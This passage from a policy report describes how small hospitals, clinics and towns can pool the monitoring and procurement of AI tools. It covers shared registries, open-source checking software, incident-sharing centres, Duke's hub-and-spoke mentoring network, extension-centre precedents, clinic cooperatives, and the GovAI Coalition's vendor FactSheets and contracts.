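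The site must also register for Assess-AI. A site could meet this criterion without submitting data every month, and so contribute little to the benchmark. In December 2024, Southcoast Health (2024) described itself as one of 13 US health systems with the recognition. The program has since expanded, and in 2026 the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland, became its first participant outside the United States.

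ARCH-AI relies on sites to attest to their own practices, but ACR is now adding accreditation, which includes an independent assessment of how facilities choose, test, monitor and govern AI. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that ten pilot sites will begin in early 2027. The program will cover FDA-regulated tools and some that the FDA does not regulate. Accreditation could give small hospitals a reason to monitor their tools, since *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* notes that continuous monitoring is not required in US radiology practice.

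For a practice with up to five radiologists and five locations, Assess-AI costs $1,500, plus a one-time $500 fee for organizations new to ACR's registries. The largest organizations pay $12,500. At $100 an hour, $1,500 equals 15 hours of staff time, and setup could easily take longer. Staff have to sign a data agreement, install ACR Connect, link it to the systems that hold scans, reports and AI results, and check that no identifying details reach the registry. They also have to watch for incomplete records, because the registry cannot compare the AI result with the report if either is missing.

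Coombs and colleagues expect most later work to come when a hospital upgrades a scanner or changes a model's version. Hospitals that already report to another ACR registry, such as one for radiation doses, have much of the software in place. A rural hospital that sends its scans to a remote radiology group may not hold the reports or the AI results, so the group would probably have to enroll.

Vendors also organize shared programs. *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that twelve US health systems formed a consortium with Aidoc, a company that sells imaging AI, and plan to share their evidence and governance lessons with the wider field. A vendor can supply technical detail that a professional society lacks, but it has a commercial interest in what such a group publishes about its products.

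### Tools that a site can run itself

A hospital can also monitor its models without sending data anywhere. In 2024, Epic released seismometer, a free, open-source package for checking predictive models. An analyst supplies the model's past scores, patients' outcomes, and characteristics such as age and sex. The software produces standard charts showing how many cases the model catches and how many warnings are false at different cut-offs, how accurate its risk estimates are, and how results differ between groups of patients. It can also relate the model's scores to what staff did and how patients fared. Epic makes many of the models that hospitals would check with seismometer, but anyone can inspect the code.

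Seismometer reduces the work of analysis, but a hospital with 20 sepsis patients a year gets the same wide interval from it as from a spreadsheet. The hospital also needs someone who can prepare the data and run software written in the Python programming language. Small hospitals could share an analyst to set up Seismometer once, then run the same analysis at each site and pool the counts.

Stanford researchers developed a check that does not depend on later outcomes. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes their Ensemble Monitoring Model, which runs five independently built models alongside a commercial brain-bleed detector. All six process the same scan, and the system measures how far the five agree with the commercial tool. If most of them disagree, the system warns the radiologist to treat the result with caution. The method needs only the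 scan and the commercial tool's answer, so it works even when the vendor keeps the tool's internal workings secret. The five models do not use the radiologist's report, so the check is unaffected if the radiologist defers to the tool.

Low agreement indicates uncertainty, not necessarily an error. The five models can also make the same mistake as the commercial tool, for example on a type of bleed that was rare in all their training data. Someone has to train them on labeled scans and test them again for each new use, which a small hospital cannot do. A laboratory or a large hospital could build one ensemble and share it with many sites, if each site has a computer that can run it.

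Another approach monitors only a tool's inputs and outputs. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) describes comparing the pattern of a tool's predictions each week with the pattern when the hospital first installed it. In the paper's example, one scanner received a software update in week 6, and the difference passed the alarm threshold in week 7. Staff paused the tool, fixed the step that prepares images for it, and returned it to use. By week 10 the pattern was normal again. This method would catch the detector that stops flagging anyone, which the concordance rate would not. But it can give a false alarm if the patients change and the tool is still working properly.

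Even large centers are still developing these methods. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019 but has only recently increased its focus on monitoring them.

### Sharing incidents

Registries count only the kinds of error that someone chose to measure. Other hospitals learn of unexpected failures only if someone reports them. Suppose an AI note-taker sometimes lists a drug that the patient has stopped taking, and each of 200 clinics notices this once every two years. It would look like a one-off mistake to each clinic. A center collecting reports from all the clinics would receive 100 a year if they reported every case, and still five if they reported only one in twenty.

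In cybersecurity, information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) do this kind of shared monitoring. US industries began to set them up after a 1998 presidential directive encouraged it. Health-ISAC serves health care, and the Multi-State ISAC serves state and local governments, though it lost its federal funding in 2025. A member that suffers an attack reports details such as the internet address the attack came from, the digital fingerprint of the malicious file and the flaw it exploited. Analysts check the report, compare it with others, remove the member's name and send out a warning. A color label tells recipients how far they may share it, from red (only the people who received it) to clear (anyone). Some warnings go out in a format that security software can read, so a town's firewall can block an address before anyone there has read the warning.

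AI failures are harder to share in this way. A malicious address is the same for every member, but a note-taker's error may depend on the product's version, the template, the type of visit and the patient's accent. A useful report would have to include those details, any harm, and how staff noticed the problem. When accuracy at UW Health fell after a template change, for example, the most useful warning for other hospitals would have identified the template. Incident reports also give no error rate, because nobody counts the visits that went well. A center could use these reports to decide what a registry should measure next.

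Removing names protects large hospitals better than small ones. A report from "a 25-bed hospital in eastern Oregon" that uses a particular product might identify the hospital to anyone in the region. A center can publish only a broad size category and keep the name private so that its analysts can ask the hospital questions. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others since 1976 and removes identifying details before sharing them. The aviation regulator also generally does not use the reports to punish people. Hospitals have a partial equivalent in patient safety organizations, which collect error reports that a 2005 federal law keeps confidential and mostly out of lawsuits. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend these organizations as a channel for reporting AI errors outside the hospital.

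Several other channels accept reports of AI incidents, but each covers only part of the problem. In 2024, the nonprofit MITRE began an exchange where organizations share anonymized reports of attacks on AI systems and failures in them. The AI Incident Database publishes cases from news stories and public submissions, so it mostly contains incidents that became news. The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, a category that excludes most AI note-takers. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it covers catastrophic risks, not a clinic's faulty notes. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security, focused on security threats to critical infrastructure.

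None of these channels suits a town whose chatbot gives residents the wrong tax deadline. The town can report the error to the vendor and the AI Incident Database, but other towns with the same chatbot will learn of it only if the vendor tells them or they happen to check the database.

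## Lending expertise to clinics and rural hospitals

A registry's dashboard is of little use to a clinic where nobody can interpret it. Mark Sendak of the Duke Institute for Health Innovation told Healthcare Dive that many safety-net providers, which treat patients regardless of their ability to pay, have no data scientist. Hiring one may not make sense, because the salary is high and the work brings in no revenue from patients. In a hub-and-spoke network, well-staffed institutions (hubs) lend their expertise to smaller ones (spokes) through advice and support.

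### How a hub-and-spoke network works

The Health AI Partnership, a group of health care organizations that Duke has led since 2021, runs the Practice Network, the best-documented network of this kind for AI. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The spokes are clinics and hospitals with little experience of AI. The hubs can be hospitals that already use it, law firms, records vendors, insurers or universities. Duke, as the coordinating center, finds out what each spoke needs and matches it with hubs. One product can require several hubs. For example, a hospital that adopts a sepsis alert may need a clinician who has worked with the alert elsewhere, an analyst to check its scores and a lawyer to read the contract.

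The partnership organizes this help around eight decisions, which it drew from interviews with 89 people in health care and related fields. *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025) lists them. The table applies them to a sepsis alert, with illustrative entries in the second and third columns.

| Decision | What the spoke does | What a hub can lend |
|---|---|---|
| Which problem to solve | Agrees that late treatment of sepsis is a priority | Results from similar hospitals |
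| What the product needs | Lists its software and available data | Questions for the vendor, contract review |
| How to measure success | Picks measures, such as time to antibiotics | Measures that other sites already use |
| How work will change | Decides who answers a warning at night | Plans that worked elsewhere |
| Whether it is safe and effective here | Extracts past scores and outcomes | Analysis code, help with the results |
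| How to introduce it | Trains staff and informs patients | Training material |
| How to monitor it | Collects figures every month | Alarm thresholds, a second opinion |
| When to update it or switch it off | Makes the decision | News of problems at other sites |

The spoke still has work to do in every row of the table. Gulamali and colleagues recommend that it keep a team with a project manager, IT staff, analysts, a clinician who champions the tool and a senior executive who can commit money. Hubs or outside firms can supply some of these people, but probably not the executive or the clinician, whose authority comes from working at the spoke.

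Spokes in the Practice Network got help through one-to-one mentoring, group sessions and office hours. According to Balu and Hasan, the office hours covered product liability, vendor contracts, quality management and community engagement. One series taught seismometer, Epic's free package for checking predictive models. Two of the five spokes were adopting Epic's models, so Epic was teaching customers to check its own products. A spoke would want someone other than Epic to help interpret a poor result.

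### What the five sites achieved

The network's first round ran from September 2024 to September 2025. Philanthropy funded it, and the sites took part for free. Four of the five sites were federally qualified health centers, which are federally funded community clinics that treat patients regardless of their ability to pay. The fifth was a community hospital.

| Site | Product |
|---|---|
| Community-University Health Care Center, Minneapolis | Epic model that predicts missed appointments |
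| Health Center of Southeast Texas, Cleveland, Texas | AI note-taker |
| North Country HealthCare, northern Arizona | AI note-taker |
| San Ysidro Health, San Diego | FDA-authorized screening for diabetic eye disease |
| WakeMed, Raleigh, North Carolina | Second version of Epic's sepsis model |

By the end, three of the five sites had successfully piloted their tools and the other two were preparing pilots for late 2025, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report* (2026). The report does not identify the three or say whether the other two went ahead, and it mentions no site that gave up. All five chose to tell patients about the AI. Most had no process for governing AI when they started, and the hubs helped them set up teams to oversee it. The sites also had trouble judging how well a tool worked, both during the pilot and afterward, so mentors helped them choose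 measures and collect baseline data.

Staff surveys showed a 53% increase in organizational AI knowledge, and 89% of spoke teams rated their knowledge as medium or high. With only five teams, the 89% must be a share of individual respondents, who rated themselves and whose number Duke does not give. Duke has also published no error rates for the note-takers and no count of the sepsis cases WakeMed's alert caught, so a "successful" pilot may mean only that staff used the tool and wanted to keep it.

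In October 2025, Gulamali and colleagues wrote that a rigorous independent evaluation was under way. As of early December 2026, the evaluation does not appear to be public, and the results above come from the organization that ran the program.

North Country's experience shows how much a spoke has to fix before it can use advice about AI. It runs 13 clinics across northern Arizona, many of them near the Navajo Nation. Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* reports that clinicians there were already using free AI tools, including ChatGPT, on their own. Jennifer Cortes, a physician, wanted an approved product with some guardrails and applied to the network. The clinics had trouble connecting to the internet almost daily. Then the organization learned that its records software would lose support in North America, which meant a year-long move to a new system. Its chief information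 officer and compliance director left. When the staff began writing rules for AI, they found that their general data rules were inadequate and had to improve those first.

North Country had no compliance director, so the network lent it people to review the documents that a director would have handled. The network could not repair the internet connection or pay for the note-taker, whose cost had made the leadership reluctant to join. Cortes expected the pilot to start in May 2025, after a delay. A later event notice, Health AI Partnership's *The Little Clinic That Could*, describes how the clinic in Kingman introduced the note-taker and how the organization built its AI governance from scratch, but gives no results. Patients may be safer if the approved tool replaced the free ones, even without a measurement of its accuracy, because the organization can at least set terms for how the vendor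 uses patients' data.

San Ysidro Health's first attempt to use AI failed. "It wasn't the vendor, it was us," its vice president Sonia Tucker told a panel, according to *HIMSS Forum Reveals how Under-resourced Health Systems Plan to Use AI* (Stewart, 2025). Before trying again, the organization worked on its culture, persuaded its chief executive and put data governance in place.

None of the five was a critical access hospital, and WakeMed is a system with several hospitals. The pilot therefore provides little evidence on whether a 25-bed hospital, where one IT manager may do everything, would be able to use this help.

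The number of hubs each spoke needs is another limit. Duke recruited ten other hubs for five spokes. Gulamali and colleagues count 1,500 community health centers and 6,200 hospitals in the country, so giving each one two hubs would require more than 15,000 hub assignments. Each hub would have to serve many spokes, which is easier if the spokes use the same product. The two sites with note-takers could share a mentor, but advice on a note-taker is of little use to WakeMed's sepsis team.

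A former member of the Duke team who helped build the partnership has founded a company, Vega Health, to bring tools from Duke and other developers to community and rural hospitals. The company had raised $5 million and signed two health systems, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. This could give small hospitals access to products they cannot build, but spokes would need to know whether a mentor has a financial interest in what they buy.

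### The precedent of Regional Extension Centers

Sendak and his colleagues want governments to pay for hubs nationwide, as they once did for electronic health records. In 2009, Congress offered payments to doctors and hospitals that adopted these records and met federal standards for using them, known as "meaningful use". The federal health IT office, ONC, also paid 60 organizations to act as Regional Extension Centers, which helped small practices, community clinics and critical access hospitals choose software, negotiate with vendors, reorganize their work and protect data. The program cost more than $700 million, according to Healthcare Dive. It aimed to support 100,000 providers and signed up almost 134,000, at roughly $5,200 each.

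American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016) describes what the centers did with that money. Most of their staff contacted each practice at least every two weeks. Some guided practices through every step, while others handed over materials and let them proceed alone. Rural centers hired people who already lived in the communities they served. Many centers also formed groups of practices that used the same software, so that users could answer each other's questions when the staff could not.

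The evaluators then compared participants with other primary care physicians in small practices or in practices with many poor patients. Among those who had no electronic records at the start, 89% of participants had adopted them by 2014, compared with 58% of non-participants. Federal payments went to 68% of participants and 12% of non-participants.

Physicians chose whether to join, so these gaps are hard to interpret. Suppose the centers had no effect, and practices interested in records adopted them 89% of the time while uninterested ones adopted them 20% of the time. If every participant was interested but 45% of non-participants were not, the adoption rates would be 89% and 58%, as observed.

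The evaluators tested for this in two ways. They first matched participants with non-participants whose practices and counties looked similar. Participants' odds of adoption were still 5.7 times as high, compared with 6.5 times in the main analysis. Matching cannot correct for interest in technology because nobody had measured it. So they also used a statistical method that requires a factor that affects whether physicians join but does not otherwise affect whether they adopt records. Their factor was the number of teaching physicians and teaching hospitals in the county. This gave odds 10 times as high, with an interval from 4.5 to 23. But teaching hospitals may also encourage nearby practices to adopt records, which would make the second method unreliable.

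However, the gap may understate the centers' effect in one way, because about 25% of non-participants said that a center or its affiliate had helped them. The centers probably sped up adoption, but the 31-point gap is a poor estimate of how much.

Adoption is also different from safety. The evaluation did not count medication errors or other harm to patients. Among physicians with electronic records, 74% of participants said the records helped them deliver better care, compared with 80% of non-participants, and more participants had found it difficult to protect patients' privacy (16% against 9%). The evaluators suggested that the centers had brought in physicians who were more skeptical of electronic records. Gulamali and colleagues accept that AI networks need a measure other than the adoption rate. If a hub helps a clinic reject a poor product, the clinic's patients benefit, but the rejection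 would count as a failure if the hub were judged by how many tools its clinics adopt.

The centers also struggled to survive without federal money. Only 22 had secured funding to continue after their grants. Most practices would not or could not pay for the help, and experienced staff left for hospitals and vendors. The centers had achieved little by negotiating with vendors, because many felt they had too few customers to earn special treatment.

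Gulamali and colleagues also cite federal telehealth centers, which helped clinics offer remote visits. The share of physicians whose practices offered telehealth rose from 25% in 2018 to 74% in 2022. The pandemic and a change in what Medicare paid for explain much of that rise, so the telehealth centers are weaker evidence than the extension centers.

### What hospital collaboratives have found

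Quality-improvement collaboratives are a closer match for safety work. Teams from several hospitals work on the same problem, such as infections from catheters, get expert advice and regularly compare results. *Evidence for the impact of quality improvement collaboratives* (Schouten, Hulscher and colleagues, 2008) covers 72 studies. Only nine had a control group, and seven of those reported some effect. *Are quality improvement collaboratives effective?* (Wells, Tamir and colleagues, 2018) covers 64 studies with stronger designs, and 83% of them reported an improvement in at least one main measure. Only eight of the 64 checked whether the gains lasted. Successful projects are also more likely to be published, which inflates such percentages.

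A collaborative can also get credit for a change that was already happening. England's "Matching Michigan" program introduced infection-control measures to intensive care units in stages. Infections fell sharply, but they were also falling in units that had not yet joined, and the researchers concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider trend.

Wells and colleagues noted that the successful collaboratives usually dealt with fairly simple parts of care, where good evidence already showed what to do. A checklist for inserting catheters fits that description, but AI monitoring does not, because there is no common standard for when a falling accuracy rate should trigger a response. Collaboratives may do better with simpler parts of oversight, such as keeping an inventory of tools, than with judging whether a model still works.

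### Cooperatives and alliances

Hubs only advise, but some clinic networks run the software. OCHIN, a nonprofit in Portland, Oregon, provides community clinics with a shared version of Epic's records system. Health center controlled networks are groups of health centers that share technology and staff with federal support. The Iowa Primary Care Association does similar work through an affiliated network, INConcertCare.

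A cooperative can test a tool once in the software its members share and switch it off for everyone if it fails. Members also get the largest savings on common work because they use the same product. But one mistake, such as a bad template for an AI note-taker, reaches every clinic at once. The cooperative may also deploy tools without asking its members, as Grande Ronde Hospital's host sometimes does.

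How much of this oversight already happens varies.

| Network | Documented | Planned or possible |
|---|---|---|
| OCHIN | Helps members measure their use of AI note-takers | Local validation and continuous monitoring |
| South Carolina's controlled network | Own risk model; a procedure for vetting vendors and checking data | Published results of those checks |
| Massachusetts League of Community Health Centers | AI playbook, shared knowledge of vendors | Joint testing |
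| Texas network of 62 health centers | Shared data platform | AI monitoring on that platform |
| Alliances of independent rural hospitals | Joint contracts and purchasing | Shared AI review |

OCHIN (2026) describes its work with Signature Health, a health center in northeast Ohio with about 30,000 patients that adopted an AI note-taker. A clinic can learn from usage data whether its clinicians rely on the tool, but not whether the notes are correct. In slides for state legislators, OCHIN lists local validation and continuous monitoring among its aims.

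South Carolina's network has gone further on paper. Center for Care Innovations' *Navigating the AI Landscape for the Safety Net* summarizes IT director Chandra Beasley's account of the network's procedure, which includes input from patients, checks on vendors for bias, validation on local data and monitoring for unequal results. The network also built its own model, which ranks patients by the quality of their care and by social factors to decide who needs attention first. Because the network both developed and oversees this model, its members would benefit from an outside check on it.

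The Massachusetts league asks health centers to include its staff in their meetings with AI vendors so that it can pass on "shared insights" to the other centers. This is sensible and takes few resources, since each center would otherwise hear the same sales pitch alone, but it does not test the vendors' products.

The Texas network is the best suited to joint testing because its 62 health centers share a data platform. They make up 78% of the health centers in the state and serve about a million patients, according to Episcopal Health Foundation's *My Texas My Health Evaluation Report* (2026). Suppose each center compared 10 AI-drafted notes a month with recordings of the visits. A center that found no serious errors in its 10 notes could rule out only a serious error rate above about 26%. If all 62 centers found none, together they could rule out an average rate above about 0.5% across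 the centers, provided they all used the same product and settings.

According to Fierce Healthcare, CHAI and the National Association of Community Health Centers announced in 2025 that controlled networks and state associations would serve as hubs for AI technology and oversight. CHAI has since replaced the program that the networks were to join, and the announcement remains a statement of intent.

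Independent rural hospitals have begun to form alliances to negotiate with insurers and buy services together without merging. More than 20 small hospitals in North Dakota formed the Rough Rider network in 2023, and a 23-hospital network followed in Missouri in September 2026. These alliances could add a shared AI committee at little cost, and the benefit could be large because independent hospitals trail system members by 35 points in checking AI for accuracy. So far, no alliance has been documented reviewing AI this way. It would be harder than in a cooperative because the members may use different records systems and therefore different AI products.

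### Capacity before compliance

Gulamali and colleagues also argue that governments should pay for help from extension centers before requiring hospitals to validate AI tools locally. If a law required local validation now, they say, hospitals without the staff to do it could not use AI at all, and the gap between rich and poor institutions would widen. With help, small hospitals could learn to test their tools, and lawmakers could add complex duties later. Some of the paper's 47 authors work for organizations that already serve as hubs or could do so, which gives them an interest in funding coming first.

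Going without AI can also harm patients. At San Ysidro, about 12% of patients have diabetes, and only 47% of those have had the recommended eye screening. Among 10,000 patients, about 640 people with diabetes would not have been screened for a disease that causes no symptoms until it damages their sight. For them, an imperfect AI screening may be much better than none. The argument is weaker for a sepsis alert, because nurses already look for sepsis and a poor alert gives them more false alarms to deal with.

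A small hospital might also be unable to follow a strict rule, because it sees too few sepsis cases to measure an alert's sensitivity precisely. A workable rule would have to accept evidence from several hospitals.

The main objection is that patients bear the risk of untested tools while their hospitals build capacity. Duke's own experience shows how large that risk can be. Balu and Hasan describe a model that predicted sepsis in children, with an AUROC of 0.82 on past records and 0.86 on a later set of patients. Duke then ran it in a silent trial, in which a model scores live patients but staff do not see its alarms. The team expected two alarms a day and got 30. In the emergency department, the model raised an alarm for almost every child within an hour of arrival.

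The cause was label leakage, meaning the model's training data gave away the answer in a form that would not exist in real use. A clinic that skipped the silent trial would have given this model to its nurses. When the team removed the step responsible and retrained the model, its AUROC on past records was still 0.78, but a measure of how many alarms are correct across all cut-offs fell from 0.48 to 0.01.

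The silent trial suggests a less demanding rule than the full local validation that Bielick and colleagues want, because it was clear without 100 sepsis cases that 30 alarms a day was wrong. A small hospital could run an alert silently for a few weeks, if the software allows it, and count the alarms with a hub's help. A law could require this check from the start for tools that call for urgent action, and leave precise estimates of accuracy to a network or registry.

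The extension centers are also better evidence for this combination than for help alone. Doctors received federal payments only if they met the standards, and the centers helped them do so. Center staff told the evaluators that doctors would find the centers' services much less appealing without the payments. The evaluators recommended that future programs combine financial incentives with assistance. A clinic that doesn't have to test its AI has little reason to spend time learning how from a hub.

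### The Rural Health Transformation Program

The Rural Health Transformation Program could pay for this help. It gives states $10 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, and the 2025 law that created it lets them spend the money on technical assistance for AI in rural hospitals. That would cover a hub's staff, but the program still lacks guidelines for evaluating AI.

States can therefore buy AI tools without paying for any testing. Texas received $281 million and proposes to work through networks like the one with 62 health centers, according to the Episcopal Health Foundation. This would fund organizations that could monitor AI for their members. Duke is exploring joint work with North Carolina's Office of Rural Health and has interviewed about 40 leaders of clinics and health IT networks in California about a program there. There is no clear evidence so far that any state is using the federal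 money to test AI products for several hospitals.

Hubs would cost little compared with the rural program's budget. All the Regional Extension Centers together cost about 1.4% of what the program will spend, before adjusting for inflation. One-thousandth of Texas's $281 million would pay for two evaluations on the scale of Canvas Medical's. But the tools will still need monitoring after the money stops in 2030. When the extension centers' funding ended, only about a third of their organizations had funding to continue, so a state that sets up hubs now would also need to decide who pays for them afterward.

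## Shared questionnaires, contracts and certificates

Hubs need money every year, but a town can copy a questionnaire or a contract clause for free. Shared paperwork is therefore the cheapest form of pooling. It also saves work for both buyers and vendors, because buyers write the questions once and each vendor answers them once for all its customers.

A common form can also give small buyers bargaining power that none of them has alone. Suppose a chatbot vendor earns $4,000 a year from each town and expects publishing its test results to cost $30,000, mostly because rivals would read them. If one town demands the results, the vendor will refuse. If 20 towns demand them and would otherwise buy elsewhere, refusing would cost the vendor $80,000 a year, so it does better to publish. But if only five of the 20 would actually leave, refusing would cost $20,000 a year, and the vendor can refuse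 all 20.

*How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) gives two reasons to expect such pressure to work. Technology companies do not want to sell different versions of a product in Los Angeles and San Francisco, and state and local agencies are important customers for AI companies. The second reason is weaker for a vendor that sells mostly to private companies and could do without the towns' business. Doty works for the City of San José, which leads the main group of this kind.

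### The GovAI Coalition

In 2023, San José asked companies how their products handled privacy and data, but they were reluctant to answer. City staff found that other governments had the same trouble. According to the GovAI Coalition, about 50 agencies came to its first meeting in early November of that year. Polsky and Doty describe a typical refusal, in which a seller of translation software told an agency that the software's accuracy figure was proprietary. The agency needed the figure to compare products in a competitive bid.

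The coalition had 140 member agencies by January 2024 and more than 850 by August 2025. It had at least 900 agencies and more than 3,000 individual members in 2026, when San José began turning it into a nonprofit (Macasero, *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*).

Much less is known about how many members use the GovAI Coalition's templates. In a poll from its first months, 9.1% of respondents had an AI policy, 45.5% were drafting one and 45.5% planned to. Those percentages are consistent with 11 respondents, or a multiple of 11, and the coalition had over 100 agencies at the time. Slides from the GovAI Coalition (2025) report that members have written AI policies from the templates, but give no number.

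The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) set a target of 200 completed questionnaires by March 2025. The coalition reported more than 50 that August. Researchers who collected the questionnaires in October 2025 obtained 39, including those with restricted access.

### The FactSheet, field by field

The questionnaire is the AI FactSheet, which a vendor completes for one product. The first version had 23 fields, and the current one, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, adds a field on data protection. The table covers all the fields. The last column uses the example of a town that wants a chatbot for residents' questions.

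| Field | What the vendor has to state | How a town could use the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, system, overview | Names and a short summary | Find other customers to call |
| Purpose, intended domain | Every function, the settings and their defaults, the field of use | Rule out a product not meant for the public |
| Training data | Sources, how often data is added, whether the vendor had the right to use it | Ask whether the town's records will be added |
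| Test data | Data and conditions of the tests | See whether the tests resembled its own use |
| Model information | Type of model, any existing model underneath | Learn who else supplies part of the product |
| Update procedure | Frequency, whether users can keep the old version, documentation | Schedule new checks |
| Inputs and outputs | Data in and out, connections to other software | Check the fit with its website |
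| Performance metrics | Measures, current results, how users can monitor them | Compare products that took the same test |
| Bias | Known biases and how the system handles them | Choose which residents' questions to try |
| Robustness | Treatment of unusual cases, whether corrections feed back in | Decide who reviews odd answers |
| Optimal and poor conditions | Minimum data, limits, likely errors | Block topics where it fails |
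| Explanation | How the system explains its output, and who can understand it | Prepare staff for complaints |
| Jurisdiction | Relevant local, state or industry rules | Pass to the town's attorney |
| Data protection | Standards followed, certificates held | Ask for the certificates |
| Monitoring and overrides | How the vendor finds problems, whether people can overrule the system | Assign someone to overrule it |
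| Managing bias | Ways to monitor or adjust it | Ask for a demonstration |
| Studies of bias or accuracy | Methods and results, by the vendor or an outside party | Read the study |
| Reporting problems | How an agency can flag errors | Put the contact in its procedures |
| Accessibility | Usability for people with disabilities, any test results | Try it with a screen reader |
| Responsible AI strategy | Link to the vendor's policy | Little |

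Even a complete answer can be hard to interpret. An earlier version of the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* includes a sample for a fictitious vendor whose product identifies sounds. For the same model, it lists an AUROC of 0.968, which looks nearly perfect, and a mean average precision of 0.357, which looks poor. Average precision, unlike AUROC, depends heavily on the share of flagged clips that are correct, which tends to be low when each sound is rare. A buyer who saw only one of these figures could easily misjudge the product.

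The sample also includes an answer that doesn't address its question. Asked how the city can report bias or poor performance, the fictitious vendor describes a web portal that displays the system's effect on "transit performance". The vendor doesn't mention any way to report problems through the portal, and the system is a sound classifier with no obvious connection to transit.

### The vendor agreement and the registry

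A FactSheet is voluntary unless a contract requires it. The coalition's Vendor Agreement, an addendum to an agency's purchase contract, requires the vendor to submit a FactSheet and keep it up to date. According to Polsky and Doty, the vendor must also explain how the system produces its output and show that it manages bias effectively.

Gehami, Doty and Jacquez (2024), who worked on the coalition for San José, listed the headings of a draft. The headings are below, with an estimate of what a small town would need to benefit from each. The published version had ten provisions.

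| Heading in the draft | What a small town would need |
|---|---|
| Risk mitigation | A list of the harms it most wants to avoid |
| Review, process | Time to read what the vendor supplies |
| Performance | A required result and an agreed way to test for it |
| Algorithmic bias | Results for different groups of residents |
| Human oversight | An employee with authority to overrule the system |
| Explainability | Someone who can judge the explanation |
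| Notice | A person who receives notices and acts on them |
| Incident response | A record of errors and a contact at the vendor |
| Ongoing monitoring | Regular figures, and someone to read them |
| Training | Staff hours |
| Auditing | Money for an auditor |

Sharing the wording does not reduce most of these costs, because they are local. A right to audit is of little use to a town that cannot afford an auditor, unless it hires one jointly with other towns that have the same clause.

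Completed FactSheets go into a registry. Under the original plan, vendors would register online, a committee would approve each entry, and only agencies would be able to see the entries and reports from other agencies that had used the products. Vendors also pledged, on the GovAI Coalition's *General Vendor Information* form, to maintain a FactSheet for each AI system they meant to sell to governments. The coalition later made the registry public and searchable. Vendors can join the coalition, but the City of San José keeps them out of activities that may involve purchasing so that they don't disqualify themselves from later bids.

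The coalition also shares finished contracts. Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub* is a searchable collection of AI contracts. Other agencies can "piggyback" on some of them, buying on the terms the first agency obtained. A town can save months of bidding this way, but it also inherits any omissions in the original terms.

### One FactSheet in a small town

Suppose a town of 6,000 people receives a FactSheet for a vendor's chatbot. According to the vendor, the chatbot runs on another company's language model, is right 95% of the time in internal tests, does badly on legal questions, and changes every three months with no option to keep the old version. No outside party has studied it.

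The town's one IT employee can use this information to block questions about evictions, plan a check after each update, and ask which company's model the chatbot uses and whether that company keeps residents' messages. She might also reject the product because nobody outside the company has tested it. She cannot verify the 95% figure or anything about the training data.

If the 95% figure is false, it is unclear who would notice. The coalition reviews FactSheets mainly for completeness, so its staff would probably miss the error. A resident who gets the wrong tax deadline has never seen the FactSheet. Another town might use the registry to report problems, but it would need to have kept count of the errors.

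The employee could test the claim with 15 questions of her own. Two wrong answers would prove little, because a chatbot that really was 95% accurate would get two or more wrong about 17% of the time. If 20 towns pooled 300 questions and found 30 errors, they could reject the claim, since a 95% accurate chatbot should make about 15 errors, give or take four. The vendor could still reply that the towns' questions were harder than its own. A claim of "95% in internal testing" is almost impossible to disprove because it does not identify the questions. A contract can fix this by naming a set of questions and a minimum score.

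### What vendors disclose

The best evidence on whether vendors answer properly comes from *Disclosure or Marketing?* by Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), who scored the 39 FactSheets on a three-point scale and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Sixteen FactSheets earned the top score on intended use and its limits, but 22 got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods".

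Vendors were no better at reporting performance. In 21 FactSheets the vendor reported no results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. Others gave a figure such as 90% accuracy on internal tests. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products. Some vendors answered with business benefits, such as the time saved on writing reports.

The vendors who filled in these forms had chosen to join a group that promotes disclosure, so other vendors would probably reveal less. The researchers worked alongside the coalition for months and wrote the paper with its leaders' cooperation, which makes the poor results more convincing.

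Vendors gave three main reasons. A FactSheet sent to a government can become public under open-records laws, which worries small companies in particular. Some vendors regard their methods as their main advantage over rivals. Many also build on models such as GPT, whose makers do not tell them what the training data contained. The coalition could partly solve this last problem by completing one entry for each common model and letting vendors refer to it. A few interviewees suggested something similar.

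Publishing the forms also gave vendors a reason to treat their FactSheets as advertisements, because future customers can search the registry. The original design, which shared the forms only with agencies, might have drawn franker answers, although a records request could still have released them.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that FactSheets work better as the start of a conversation than as a test. One agency official recalled a vendor that gave honest, imperfect answers because it "felt safe in the relationship". Using FactSheets this way suits a city with an AI program manager but helps less in a small town, because follow-up questions take the time and knowledge that the form was supposed to replace. The interviewee from the smallest city in the study, a finance specialist, did not want technical detail and asked only how a product would solve the problem.

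Coalition members therefore share the work of questioning vendors, but not the work of reading their answers. One analyst could read each FactSheet for all members, return empty answers to the vendor and publish the vendor's replies. Reviewing 39 FactSheets at two days each would take less than four months.

### Health care's model cards, playbooks and certificates

In health care, the nearest equivalent of the FactSheet is CHAI's applied model card. The developer fills in a card for one product, covering its intended use, warnings, development data and test results. A hospital only has to ask for the card and read it, but the answers are the developer's own and the card is not a certification.

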